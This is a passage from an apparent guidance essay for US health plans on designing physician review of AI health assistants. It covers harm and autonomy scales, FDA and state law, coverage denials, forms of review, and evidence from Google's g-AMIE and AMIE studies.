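| Weighing options | A conversation with a clinician, the member's own where possible, when the choice depends on preferences | Approval of the option that the AI ranked first |
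| Answering for the result | A named physician with time to reason about decisions and power to stop the product, and liability for design faults that stays with the vendor and the plan | A signature on every output |

Physician review needs to meet two more conditions to catch errors. Cases should be sent to a physician on the basis of symptoms, the member's request and random sampling, as well as the AI's stated confidence. And if the vendor counts the AI as a second check on the physician, the AI should produce its assessment before it receives the physician's. In a sample of cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's first diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI went first.

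Better AI weakens the case for some of these requirements more than others. If a vendor can show that its product misses fewer emergencies than its reviewers would, the plan can reasonably rely on testing and monitoring to catch errors instead of individual review. But that evidence doesn't justify removing the named physician or no longer offering a conversation to someone in Tomás's position. The contract should therefore state the reason for each review step, so that a vendor can't use a new accuracy study to cancel them all.

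## Deciding which functions need review and what the law already demands

A single review rule can't work for an assistant that both books visits and drafts prescriptions. If the rule is strict enough for prescriptions, physicians will also have to spend time approving appointments. The American Medical Association's guidance, which a 2026 AMA resolution quotes, calls for oversight in proportion to the harm an AI system might do, and that harm depends on the function.

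Review before release is the strictest option, but a plan can also choose between two lighter ones. In review on escalation, a physician sees only the cases that the AI, a rule or the member refers. In review after the fact, a physician examines a sample of completed cases.

### How to sort a product

1. List the functions from a few hundred real or test conversations. A brochure will leave out things that the assistant does when a member happens to ask.
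2. For each function, write down what the AI produces, who receives it, and what happens next if nobody steps in.
3. Rate the harm that a wrong output could do if nobody checked it.
4. Record who has to approve the output before it takes effect.
5. Find the law that governs the function in each state where the plan has members.
6. Choose the lightest review that the harm, the AI's autonomy and the law permit, and record the reason.
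7. Decide what happens when a conversation moves from one function to another.

The last step is easy to skip. Suppose a member asks for an appointment about a headache and the assistant offers Thursday. She then types that the pain came on within seconds and that she has never had one like it. The assistant is now doing triage, so the triage rules must apply before it confirms the booking. If the vendor applies those rules only inside a feature labeled "symptom checker", the assistant will still book her for Thursday. A plan can test for this with little effort by writing 50 conversations that start with an administrative request and mention a dangerous symptom halfway through.

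### Rating the harm

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) offers a scale for the third step. The council (HSCC) is a coalition of private healthcare organizations that advises the US government on threats to the sector. Staff from the insurers CareFirst BlueCross BlueShield and Select Health contributed to the guide. The voluntary guide includes sample contract clauses, but the council wants buyers to classify a product before they evaluate any vendor.

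| Level | What a failure could do | Part that people play | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Nothing that affects care, safety or significant sums of money | Users easily notice and correct errors | Email autocomplete, meeting scheduling |
| Medium | Affect individual patients or transactions | People keep full control and review all outputs | Decision support where a clinician makes the final decision |
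| High | Affect several patients, a department or significant sums of money | The AI substantially influences important decisions | AI-driven triage, automated dosing recommendations, fraud detection with automatic claim denials |
| Critical | Cause serious harm, death or catastrophic losses | The AI decides alone or nearly alone | Diagnosis without physician review, AI-controlled insulin pumps |

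The scale combines how bad an error could be with who is there to catch it. An assistant that suggests diagnoses is Critical without physician review but looks Medium if clinicians review every output. A vendor that promises "physician oversight" will therefore claim Medium, and a buyer who accepts that rating has less reason to demand proof that the oversight works. The third step assumes that nobody checks, so that the plan can base the level of protection on the unprotected risk.

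The council rates AI-driven triage as High, which suits a hospital tool that sends its output to a nurse. But when an AI assistant tells a member with chest tightness to rest at home, no nurse is involved and the member could die, so this use fits the council's description of Critical. A medical director could defend either rating, but I would base the level of review on the worse outcome.

### Rating the autonomy

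Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a scale for the fourth step, published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research on 24 November. It has five levels, shown here with examples from a health plan:

- **A0, informational support:** an article about migraine
- **A1, advisory decision support:** a list of possible diagnoses for a clinician to consider
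- **A2, human-confirmed execution:** a prescription that is ready to send once a physician approves it
- **A3, bounded delegated action:** a booking that the AI makes by itself within set limits
- **A4, adaptive autonomous management:** a drug dose that the AI adjusts over several months as new readings arrive

The move from A1 to A2 matters because the AI starts to prepare something that can be carried out. At A1, a clinician who reads a suggestion still has to write the order and may reconsider while writing it. At A2, the clinician only has to click to approve a finished order, so Liu and Liu require explicit, informed approval of the individual case before anything is released. At A3, the AI acts under rules approved in advance, and nobody reviews the individual case first.

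*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also treats the step from advice to delegated execution as the critical one. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* similarly distinguishes drafting a set of orders from placing them, and adds that human oversight is most useful before an action that is serious or hard to reverse.

Liu and Liu classify each task together with the action the AI takes, so one task can appear at several levels. Suggesting to a physician that a member's blood-pressure drug is due for renewal is A1, preparing the renewal for signature is A2, and sending it to the pharmacy under a standing rule is A3. If a vendor says only that its product "does refills", the buyer can't tell which of these it does.

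The scale is harder to apply to advice that goes directly to members. When the assistant tells a member to stay home, a vendor could call the advice A1 because the AI executes no order, but A1 support normally goes to a clinician who can disagree with it. It is safer to treat sending the advice as the action, which makes the function A3 if no clinician approves the message first.

A plan needs both scales, because autonomy alone is a poor guide to danger. Booking a flu shot and telling a member with chest pain to rest are both A3 on this reading. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* makes the same point about trials, where an internal summary and a consent explanation for participants can have equal autonomy but very different consequences. No agreed formula converts the two ratings into an amount of review. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds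 that existing frameworks don't define how oversight should grow with autonomy. Liu and Liu want independent researchers to test whether different people assign the same levels.

### Six functions of the hypothetical assistant

The levels below are judgments, and a plan's clinical committee could reasonably dispute some of them. The impact ratings are for output that nobody checks.

| Function | Impact | Autonomy | Minimum review |
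|---|---|---|---|
| Book a routine visit | Low | A3 | No physician review, but any mention of a symptom starts the triage rules |
| Explain a lab result to the member | High | A3 | Review on escalation for results outside limits that the medical director sets; a sample of the rest after the fact |
| Rate urgency | Critical | A3 | Emergency advice goes out at once. Review before release if the member reports a listed danger symptom and the AI advises anything less; a sample of the rest after the fact |
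| Suggest a diagnosis to the member | Critical | A3, or A2 once a physician approves each message | Review before release |
| Draft a prescription | High, or Critical for drugs such as insulin and opioids | A2 | Review before release |
| Prepare a coverage determination | High | A2 for denials | A qualified clinician decides every denial on medical grounds; a sample of automatic approvals after the fact |

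The urgency row treats the two kinds of error differently. Holding back "go to the emergency department" until a physician approves it could mean the member loses the time the advice was meant to save. Holding back "see your doctor this week" is much less harmful, provided the assistant shows the more cautious advice while the member waits.

This also makes the workload manageable. Suppose 10,000 of the hypothetical plan's 100,000 conversations mention a symptom on the danger list, and the assistant sends 3,000 of those members straight to emergency care. A physician reviews the other 7,000 conversations before release, which takes 583 hours a year at five minutes each, compared with 8,333 hours for all 100,000. If 160 of the 200 undertriaged emergencies are among the 7,000, the physician sees one in about every 44 cases, compared with one in 500 under random selection. In the remaining 40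 emergencies, the member mentions no listed symptom, so the physician won't see the conversation unless the member asks or a sample includes it.

Review before release is a sensible default for the diagnosis row, because a member who reads the name of a disease may start or stop treatment. This row is the most debatable, since a mediocre reviewer could make a good AI's output worse, so the default holds only until the plan has measured which errors the vendor's reviewers catch and which they introduce. The plan could also turn the function off for members and send the suggestion only to their clinicians, which would make it A1.

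### Why the FDA's exemption depends on a clinician

Under US law, software intended to diagnose or treat disease can be a medical device, which brings it under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on how it applies that exemption, issued on 6 January and reissued with minor corrections on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but the statute is. A function is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

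- It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a continuous glucose monitor.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health care professional or gives one recommendations.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

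The last condition justifies the exemption, because a trained person will test the software's advice against their own judgment. To make that possible, the FDA recommends that the vendor identify the information the software used, describe in plain language how the software was developed and validated, and point out anything missing from the patient's data. The agency also warns that urgency increases automation bias, because a professional in a hurry can't weigh other information, so it doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the condition.

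Whether the FDA enforces device rules against clinical software can depend on how urgent the situation is. The agency doesn't intend to enforce them against software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk for a clinician from ordinary records, but it does if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Likewise, it would not enforce them against a tool that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but would if the tool did so for acute back pain after an injury. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained in a March FDA presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that since the January revision, urgency no longer counts against a tool under the condition about supporting a professional, but still does under the condition about independent review.

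A member-facing assistant fails the test for the exemption earlier, because a member isn't a health care professional. The FDA classifies software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device. The exemption doesn't require a physician, since the agency's definition of a professional includes nurses, pharmacists, psychologists and others. A vendor that cites the guidance as the reason for its physician review overstates what the guidance requires.

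A vendor would not qualify for the exemption by having a physician review a sample of the AI's advice after members have received it. Review before release might help if the AI addresses its draft to the physician, shows the basis for it, and leaves the physician time to disagree. That could work for an explanation of a cholesterol result, but it is unlikely to work for emergency triage, the function that most needs review, because the decision is urgent whoever receives it.

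The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk software functions, even if they count as devices. Its list includes software that turns a checklist of common symptoms into a list of possible conditions and advice on when to consult a professional, and software that uses a questionnaire to recommend a type of health care facility. Both sound similar to a symptom checker. But an open-ended conversation that draws on the member's medical record goes well beyond a questionnaire, and according to the FDA, its general policy for self-management software covers only products that don't suggest specific treatments.

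In an April 2026 Los Angeles Times op-ed, emergency physician Hashem Zikry argued that the most autonomous clinical AI is in practice the least regulated. He works for Counsel Health, and this conclusion would help the company's purchasing standard, but his description of the gap is fair. There is a defined exemption for software that a doctor can check, but the FDA has yet to spell out the full oversight that presumably applies to software that advises patients on its own.

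The agency has started to address this. In August 2026 it published FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. It rates each function by how independently the AI acts and how harmful a wrong output could be. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the four positions on the first of these ratings:

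- information that doesn't direct action
- information that directs action
- action under a professional's supervision
- fully autonomous action

A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care counts as directing action. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports that advice on whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain ranks high on the risk grid, even though it is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower its position. The FDA would also assess whole conversations, because a chat can start with information and move on to directing action, and it would count sending everyone to the emergency department as harm. This approach suits member-facing triage better than a scale based on who carries out an order.

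*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that comments closed on 19 October and that the FDA received hundreds of them. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the head of the agency's digital health center wants formal guidance to follow. Vendors have a way to get clearance in the meantime. Innolitics cites a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, that pairs an AI conversation with a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision.

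The FDA looks at each function of a product separately, so a vendor's statement that "we're not FDA-regulated" is too general. For now, a plan should ask the vendor to state in writing whether each function is a device and whether the FDA has cleared it. If the vendor relies on an exemption or on the agency's decision not to enforce, it should name the specific provision.

### State laws on diagnosis, treatment and therapy

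By August 2025 at least 29 states and the District of Columbia had passed a law on AI in healthcare, according to Avalere Health's *State Oversight of AI in Healthcare*. The laws on care differ in what they restrict and in who must comply, which matters just as much to a plan.

| State | What the law requires | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | A practitioner may use AI for diagnosis and treatment planning within their license, but must review the AI's records and make the final decision | The practitioner |
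| Nevada | AI may not provide behavioral health care directly | Behavioral health providers and companies that offer AI for such care |
| Illinois | A licensed professional must conduct therapy; AI may not hold therapeutic conversations or make therapeutic decisions independently | Anyone who offers therapy to the public, including companies |
| California | A clinical message from generative AI needs a disclaimer and directions for reaching a human, unless a licensed provider has reviewed it. AI may not present itself as a licensed clinician | Health facilities, clinics and practices for the messages; AI developers and deployers for the false presentation |

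Texas requires a practitioner who uses AI to review its work, but this duty applies to nobody when an assistant advises members with no practitioner involved. Other state laws, including those on practicing medicine without a license, may still apply to that assistant. If a plan hires a Texas physician to supervise the assistant's diagnoses, the physician may take on the duty, and reading a monthly sample may not satisfy it. Counsel should settle both questions before the plan chooses a form of review.

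Physician review doesn't make AI therapy legal in Illinois or Nevada. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025 prohibits AI from holding therapeutic conversations, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed professionals may still use AI for administrative work and some other support. A plan therefore has to separate recognizing a crisis from treating it. An assistant that detects suicidal thoughts and connects the member to a crisis line is doing triage. If it then spends twenty minutes helping the member work through those thoughts, it is probably doing therapy, and the plan should have it hand over to a person well before then.

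California relies mainly on disclosure. Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires a disclaimer on AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information unless a licensed provider reviews them. This gives providers a reason to review messages but doesn't require it. The bill applies to facilities and medical practices, so it may cover the medical group that supplies a vendor's physicians even where it doesn't cover the health plan. Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI from using titles or wording that suggest a licensed person is providing the care.

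New York's AI bills from 2026 are easy to confuse. The one with the most serious consequences for health plans was introduced in March. According to Zikry, it would treat clinical AI much like a person practicing medicine without a license, which could make even basic medical guidance unlawful. A plan with New York members should have counsel confirm that bill's status before launch. In November, Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a different bill, which would have required generative AI platforms to warn users that output may be inaccurate. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that she found it too broad and possibly unconstitutional.

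On 28 October, Hochul signed a law to protect minors from "unsafe AI companion features", effective 1 January 2027. It could also cover a health assistant. The prohibited features include using health information that a minor shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). But a 16-year-old on a parent's health plan may want the assistant to remember her asthma, and her safety may depend on it. The law excludes some customer service uses, so the plan has to find out whether its assistant qualifies for that exclusion. The state attorney general can sue over violations, and penalties can include shutting down the chatbot, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

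Some states are moving the other way. Utah is going ahead with a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions, although the state's medical licensing board asked for it to be suspended, according to Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026). A national plan may therefore need different review settings for the same function in different states. Applying the strictest rule everywhere would be simpler but would add some unnecessary review.

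### Coverage determinations are a separate decision

Whether a member needs a scan is a clinical question, while whether the plan will pay for it is a coverage determination. The two often use the same records, and both may depend on whether the scan is medically necessary, but the plan saves money when it denies coverage. A denial is also a formal decision that the member can appeal. Lawmakers have gone further in requiring human review for coverage determinations than for clinical advice.

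California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect on 1 January 2025. It allows health plans and insurers to use AI to review requests for care, but the AI may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision. McDermott's *AI in employer-sponsored group health plans* slightly understates the restriction by describing it as a ban on relying solely on AI to deny such claims.

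Texas has a broader law, Senate Bill 815, which bars payers from using AI to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", as Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. Commonly, the AI recommends a denial and a physician confirms it. If the physician relied on that recommendation, a regulator could argue that the AI "partly" made the decision. The state insurance department can audit how plans use these systems, so a plan should be able to show what the physician read besides the recommendation.

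Since 2024, the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has required Medicare Advantage plans to decide medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history and the treating physician's recommendations. Before a plan issues a denial based on medical necessity, a physician or another appropriate professional with relevant expertise must review it. In a February 2024 memo, CMS said plans could use an algorithm to help make these decisions as long as they still met every requirement. The agency later proposed separate guardrails for AI but left them out of the rule it finalized in April 2025, so the restriction on AI comes from general rules about how plans make decisions.

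The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on workplace benefits, generally keeps state insurance law from applying directly to self-funded employers. It also requires the people who run a plan to act prudently and solely in members' interests. McDermott concludes that leaving important denials to an AI nobody can inspect risks breaching that duty, and that a human should keep final authority. Employers rarely run the AI themselves and usually hire a large insurer to process claims, but McDermott warns that an employer could also fall short of its duty by failing to ask whether and how that insurer uses AI.

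The policy that American Medical Association delegates adopted in June 2026 is stricter than most of these rules, though it binds no health plan. The association opposes autonomous or semiautonomous AI as a substitute for physician review in coverage determinations, and wants the reviewing physicians to have appropriate expertise. It also wants plans to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind a denial. It will push for a full annual review of these tools and for extra audits after significant changes to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines. Those extra audits are worth requiring for clinical functions too, since a model update can alter triage advice as easily as a denial.

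A physician's signature serves few of the purposes of these rules if the physician hasn't read the file, which was the complaint about Cigna's rapid claim reviews.

### How triage turns into steering

A plan can buy an assistant for triage and end up using it to control spending without deciding to. The assistant might first show costs and network status beside its urgency advice, which members find useful. Later, it ranks urgent care above the emergency department whenever its urgency assessment is uncertain. The finance department then starts paying the vendor for emergency visits avoided. Eventually, someone in claims notices that the advice is on file and could help contest the bills of members who ignored it.

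The hypothetical plan's assistant sends 3,000 members a year to emergency care, of whom 1,800 have true emergencies and 1,200 don't. Suppose the plan asks the vendor to cut the total by 300, and the vendor makes the AI slightly less cautious. If 15 of the 300 members no longer sent have emergencies, the number of undertriaged emergencies rises from 200 to 215. The change still looks very successful, because the other 285 were false alarms.

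The plan hasn't refused to pay for anything, so none of those 15 members receives a denial notice or has a decision to appeal. Laws such as SB 1120 may never apply, even though the plan has influenced care for financial reasons more effectively than a denial would have.

Reducing emergency visits isn't wrong in itself. False alarms cost members time and money, and the FDA's discussion paper treats excessive escalation as a harm. The warning sign is a target for fewer visits without an equally prominent count of missed emergencies. Several restrictions would help to keep the decisions apart:

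- The AI rates urgency without access to prices, benefits or network status.
- The assistant compares costs only among places that can treat a problem of that urgency.
- The medical director approves any change to the triage threshold, as a clinical change.
- Claims staff can't use the assistant's advice as a reason to deny payment.

The last restriction also protects the plan. In Texas, a denial based on the assistant's advice could count as partly made by AI. Federal law requires most plans to judge emergency coverage by whether a reasonable person with those symptoms would have sought emergency care, and a chatbot's reassurance is poor evidence that a frightened member who went anyway acted unreasonably.

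### Members in Europe

The European Union's AI Act matters to a US plan mainly if the plan offers the assistant to people in the EU. The act classifies emergency patient triage systems and AI in many medical devices as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 14 doesn't specify a physician, but a separate article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

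Under the act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. A plan with European members should take its deadline from the current consolidated text of the act, because many published timelines still show the original dates.

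## Choosing who reviews, what they see and when

A rule that a physician must review an output leaves open when the review happens. The physician might read the output before the member does, 15 minutes later or at the end of the month, and a vendor could describe any of these as keeping a human in the loop. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) defines this more narrowly in a diagram on AI and clinical decisions. A human is "in the loop" if they approve an output before anyone acts on it, and "on the loop" if the AI acts while they watch and step in when necessary. AMIA also warns in the diagram that a human "check" is not enough and that the timing of clinicians' involvement matters.

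### The forms of review, step by step

In review before release, the AI questions the member and drafts its advice, but the software holds the draft in a queue. A physician reads the draft beside the transcript, then approves it, changes it or calls the member. The physician can catch any error that the transcript reveals, such as advice to wait two days with a symptom that needs care that night. But the physician will usually miss a symptom that never came up because the AI didn't ask about it. The member also has to wait, so the plan needs to set a maximum waiting time.

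Some products nearly meet this standard. *Conversational Medical AI* (2024) describes Mo, an assistant on the telehealth platform Alan. A general practitioner has to rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes, and can hide a message or stop Mo altogether. Afterwards the doctor reads the whole conversation and checks in with the patient. But the patient can read a message before the doctor does. If Mo tells a member at eleven at night that her chest tightness is probably muscular, she may be asleep before the doctor reviews the message.

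In review on escalation, the AI answers most members by itself. When the AI, a rule or the member triggers an escalation, a physician reads the conversation, checks the member's record and contacts the member. This form is attractive because physicians spend their time on fewer, harder cases.

If the AI chooses which cases to escalate, an emergency it fails to recognize never reaches the physician who could correct its advice. In an example from *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a patient wrote that their seizures had increased from about once a month to once or twice a week after a change of medication. The model called this a red flag, then advised contacting the neurologist "today or tomorrow". Clinicians judged that the patient needed to reach the neurologist that same day or go to an emergency department. A vendor that escalates only the cases its AI rates as emergencies would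 not send this one to a physician. A rule that escalates every report of worsening seizures would catch it, whatever the AI concluded.

Some developers use a score to decide which cases need human review. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) tests software that automatically accepts a case if the case's score passes a threshold the researchers set in advance. The paper's cost figures include computing but not clinicians' review time, which is probably the larger expense for a health plan. A buyer offered such a score should ask how many missed emergencies were among the cases the software accepted.

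In review after the fact, a physician reads a sample of finished conversations, preferably with a record of what happened to each member, and reports the errors. The sample can include conversations that the AI treated as routine, so the physician can find mistakes that the AI never flagged. The physician can also spot recurring errors. The correction usually comes too late for the members in the sample, although a physician who reads conversations within a day could still phone some of them.

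The hypothetical plan shows how much these arrangements differ. As before, the assumptions are that the member mentions a listed danger symptom in 160 of the 200 undertriaged emergencies and that a reviewer catches 60% of the errors they see. The escalation queue holds 15,000 conversations, 7,000 from the danger list and 8,000 referred by members or the AI. A further, pessimistic assumption is that none of the other 40 emergencies is among those 8,000.

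| Arrangement | Conversations a physician reads | Undertriaged emergencies among them | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything before release | 100,000 | 200 | 120 |
| Escalation by symptom rule, member request and AI | 15,000 | 160 | 96 |
| Escalation by the AI alone | However many it refers | 0 at worst | 0 at worst |
| Random sample after the fact | 2,000 | About 4 | 0 |

Reading all 100,000 conversations catches only 24 more emergencies than reading 15,000. The gain could be even smaller, because reviewers may become less alert when 499 of every 500 conversations contain no emergency. A better symptom list could catch some of those 24 with less reading. But the result in the second row depends entirely on the symptom rule. Without that rule, the plan might offer no protection against the error of greatest concern, even with an escalation process and physicians on duty.

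### Google's design for review before release

The fullest published design for review before release comes from Google. In July 2025, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, described g-AMIE, a "guardrailed" version of Google's AMIE system. It takes a patient's history and leaves all individual advice to a physician. A consultation goes through these steps:

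1. The AI asks about the complaint and the patient's medical history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to tell them apart.
2. A separate AI agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual advice.
3. The AI reads its summary back to the patient, asks what it has missed and explains that a physician will see the transcript.
4. It writes a clinical note with the patient's account, any measurements, an assessment and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
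5. A primary care physician reads the note beside the transcript, edits whatever needs it, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The third step mattered in one of the test cases, in which an actor played a 47-year-old woman with a probable stomach ulcer. The AI asked about her meals, pain and medication, but she didn't mention that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a possible sign of bleeding, until it invited her to add anything it had missed. If the AI had ended the chat one question earlier, the transcript would not have included this symptom for reviewers to see.

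Actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, then reviewed all the drafts without knowing who had done the interview. Independent physicians graded the results, but an AI grader scored the accuracy of the first diagnosis.

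| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct diagnosis in first place | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Messages the reviewer sent, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Cases where the reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

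The first four rows favor Google. The last row is a problem for anyone selling physician review, because the good overall quality came mostly from the AI's draft. Reviewers' edits improved the diagnoses in four of g-AMIE's 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The graders thought the reviewer's final decision was right in only half of the cases, and that the reviewer had edited the message poorly in another 43.3%.

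Missed escalations worry a health plan more than diagnostic errors do. The graders found that care plans from all three groups often left out an escalation that the patient needed and seldom included an unnecessary one. Reviewers commonly added escalations, so their edits at least addressed the more frequent error. A health plan should ask its vendor how many needed escalations were missing before review and how many were still missing afterward.

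Vedadi and colleagues offer several reasons why the edits didn't help more. The reviewers had no training for this task. They sometimes edited for billing or for other doctors, while the graders may have had a different purpose in mind. Graders also disagree with one another. The screen let reviewers only send the message or request a follow-up, and in interviews they asked for ways to phone the patient, order tests or call an ambulance. A vendor could fix all of this except the graders' disagreements, so the result may be a low estimate of what review can do, though it is still the best estimate available for this design.

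Reviewers consistently corrected invented and garbled facts, according to the researchers' reading of the edits. In one note, for example, g-AMIE left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then treated the supposed absence of that pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. Reviewers could catch such errors because the transcript was on the same screen. If a vendor shows its physicians only the AI's summary, they cannot notice what the summary omits.

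The researchers report that a review took about 40% less time than a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) reports that the actors in that study were told to finish within 20 minutes, so a review probably took 12 minutes at most. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' drafts. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, attribute this to the AI's long notes and add that the physicians found reviewing mentally demanding.

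### AMIE in a primary care clinic

In March 2026, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center reported on AMIE's use with real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. They recruited adults with urgent care appointments at a large primary care practice in Boston, and each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients what might be wrong, framed as possibilities to discuss with their clinician.

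The protection came from live supervision. One of seven board-certified internists watched each chat on a shared screen, and had to interrupt in any of these situations:

- an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else
- serious distress because of the chat
- potential for clinical harm from what AMIE wrote
- a request from the patient to stop

When the chat ended, the supervisor spoke with the patient and corrected any mistakes. The patient then saw a different clinician, who had access to the transcript.

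Of the 114 patients who started, 100 completed the chat. The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but they spoke up three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE for treating a past operation as upcoming. The count of zero safety stops therefore leaves out two conversations out of 100 in which a physician thought the patient needed more on emergencies than AMIE had provided.

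For the 98 patients who went on to their appointments, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Physicians who graded the work without knowing its source found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the treatment plans. The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective, but the clinicians had the patient's record and could examine the patient and read AMIE's transcript.

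A health plan can't use the absence of safety stops to judge how the AI handles emergencies. Clinic staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care, and the team excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The sample is also too small to reliably detect rare errors. If an event doesn't happen in 100 conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Undertriaged emergencies make up 0.2% of the hypothetical plan's conversations, so a random sample of 100 would have an 82% chance of containing none. The plan would need to sample about 1,500 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

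Actors are also imperfect stand-ins for patients because they know which disease they have, stick to the script and don't lose interest halfway through. In the clinic, two patients had to leave the study because they wanted to talk about something other than the reason on their appointment, a pregnancy in one case and a mental health problem in the other. Real patients also trusted AMIE less than actors had in earlier studies, and fewer than half thought it seemed honest and trustworthy. People who distrust an assistant may tell it less, which leaves both the AI and the reviewer with less information.

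In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned in the AMIE study, they reported having had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit. A contract therefore shouldn't count sending a transcript to a doctor as review. AMIE's confidence rose during the conversation whether or not its diagnoses were right, which is another reason not to rely on low confidence to trigger escalation. The team switched to a faster, smaller model after 50 patients because AMIE had become slow, so each model handled 50 of the study's 100 conversations.

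Live supervision uses at least as much physician time as an ordinary consultation, so no plan will run 100,000 conversations this way, but it could suit a launch. The Boston team started with ten patients, then stopped recruiting until staff had read every transcript and checked that the supervision worked. A plan could start the same way at little cost.

### Who the reviewer should be

The World Medical Association's definition calls for a licensed physician, while the FDA and many state laws accept other professionals. This choice matters at the Boston clinic, where 12 of the 100 patients had appointments with nurse practitioners, who work there without direct physician oversight. It is hard to argue that a nurse practitioner who may treat a sore throat alone can't check an AI's advice about one.

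There is little evidence on nurses as reviewers, since every reviewer in the g-AMIE study was a physician. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants in that study did better than the early-career physicians at several parts of the interview, but they were more experienced, and the researchers warn against treating this as a comparison of the professions. One workable division is for a nurse to review escalated conversations first, with authority to raise the urgency at once, while only a physician could approve less urgent advice for a member who reports a danger symptom. A plan shouldn't call its service physician review if nurses can close cases without a physician, though the service may still be good.

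Requiring a "licensed physician" is also too loose, because a pathologist who hasn't seen a patient in years would qualify. For reviews of urgency decisions, the plan should ask for physicians currently practicing emergency, family or internal medicine, with pediatricians for young children and someone experienced in obstetrics for pregnant members. Google's reviewers had at least five years' experience and had supervised other clinicians. Training in the review task is just as important. Before their study began, the Boston supervisors went through the stop criteria and the safety plan for each one.

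The physician's license must cover the state where the member is during the conversation, which may not be the state in the address on file. One patient in the Boston study lost her telehealth appointment because she was outside Massachusetts that day. A national plan will face this problem often, since students go away to college and families travel on vacation. The assistant should ask for the member's location at the start and send the case to a physician licensed there. Counsel should advise whether a physician who only reads finished conversations and never contacts the member needs the same license.

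Independent review is harder to arrange. If the vendor employs the reviewers, each correction they make is evidence against their employer's product, and the vendor decides how much time they get for reviews. If the plan employs them, they work for the organization that pays for emergency visits and so has a reason to want fewer of them. A separate medical group avoids both problems in principle, but it still wants its contract renewed. A sensible compromise is for the vendor's physicians, who know the product, to do the daily reviews, and for physicians chosen and paid by the plan to recheck a sample of their decisions.

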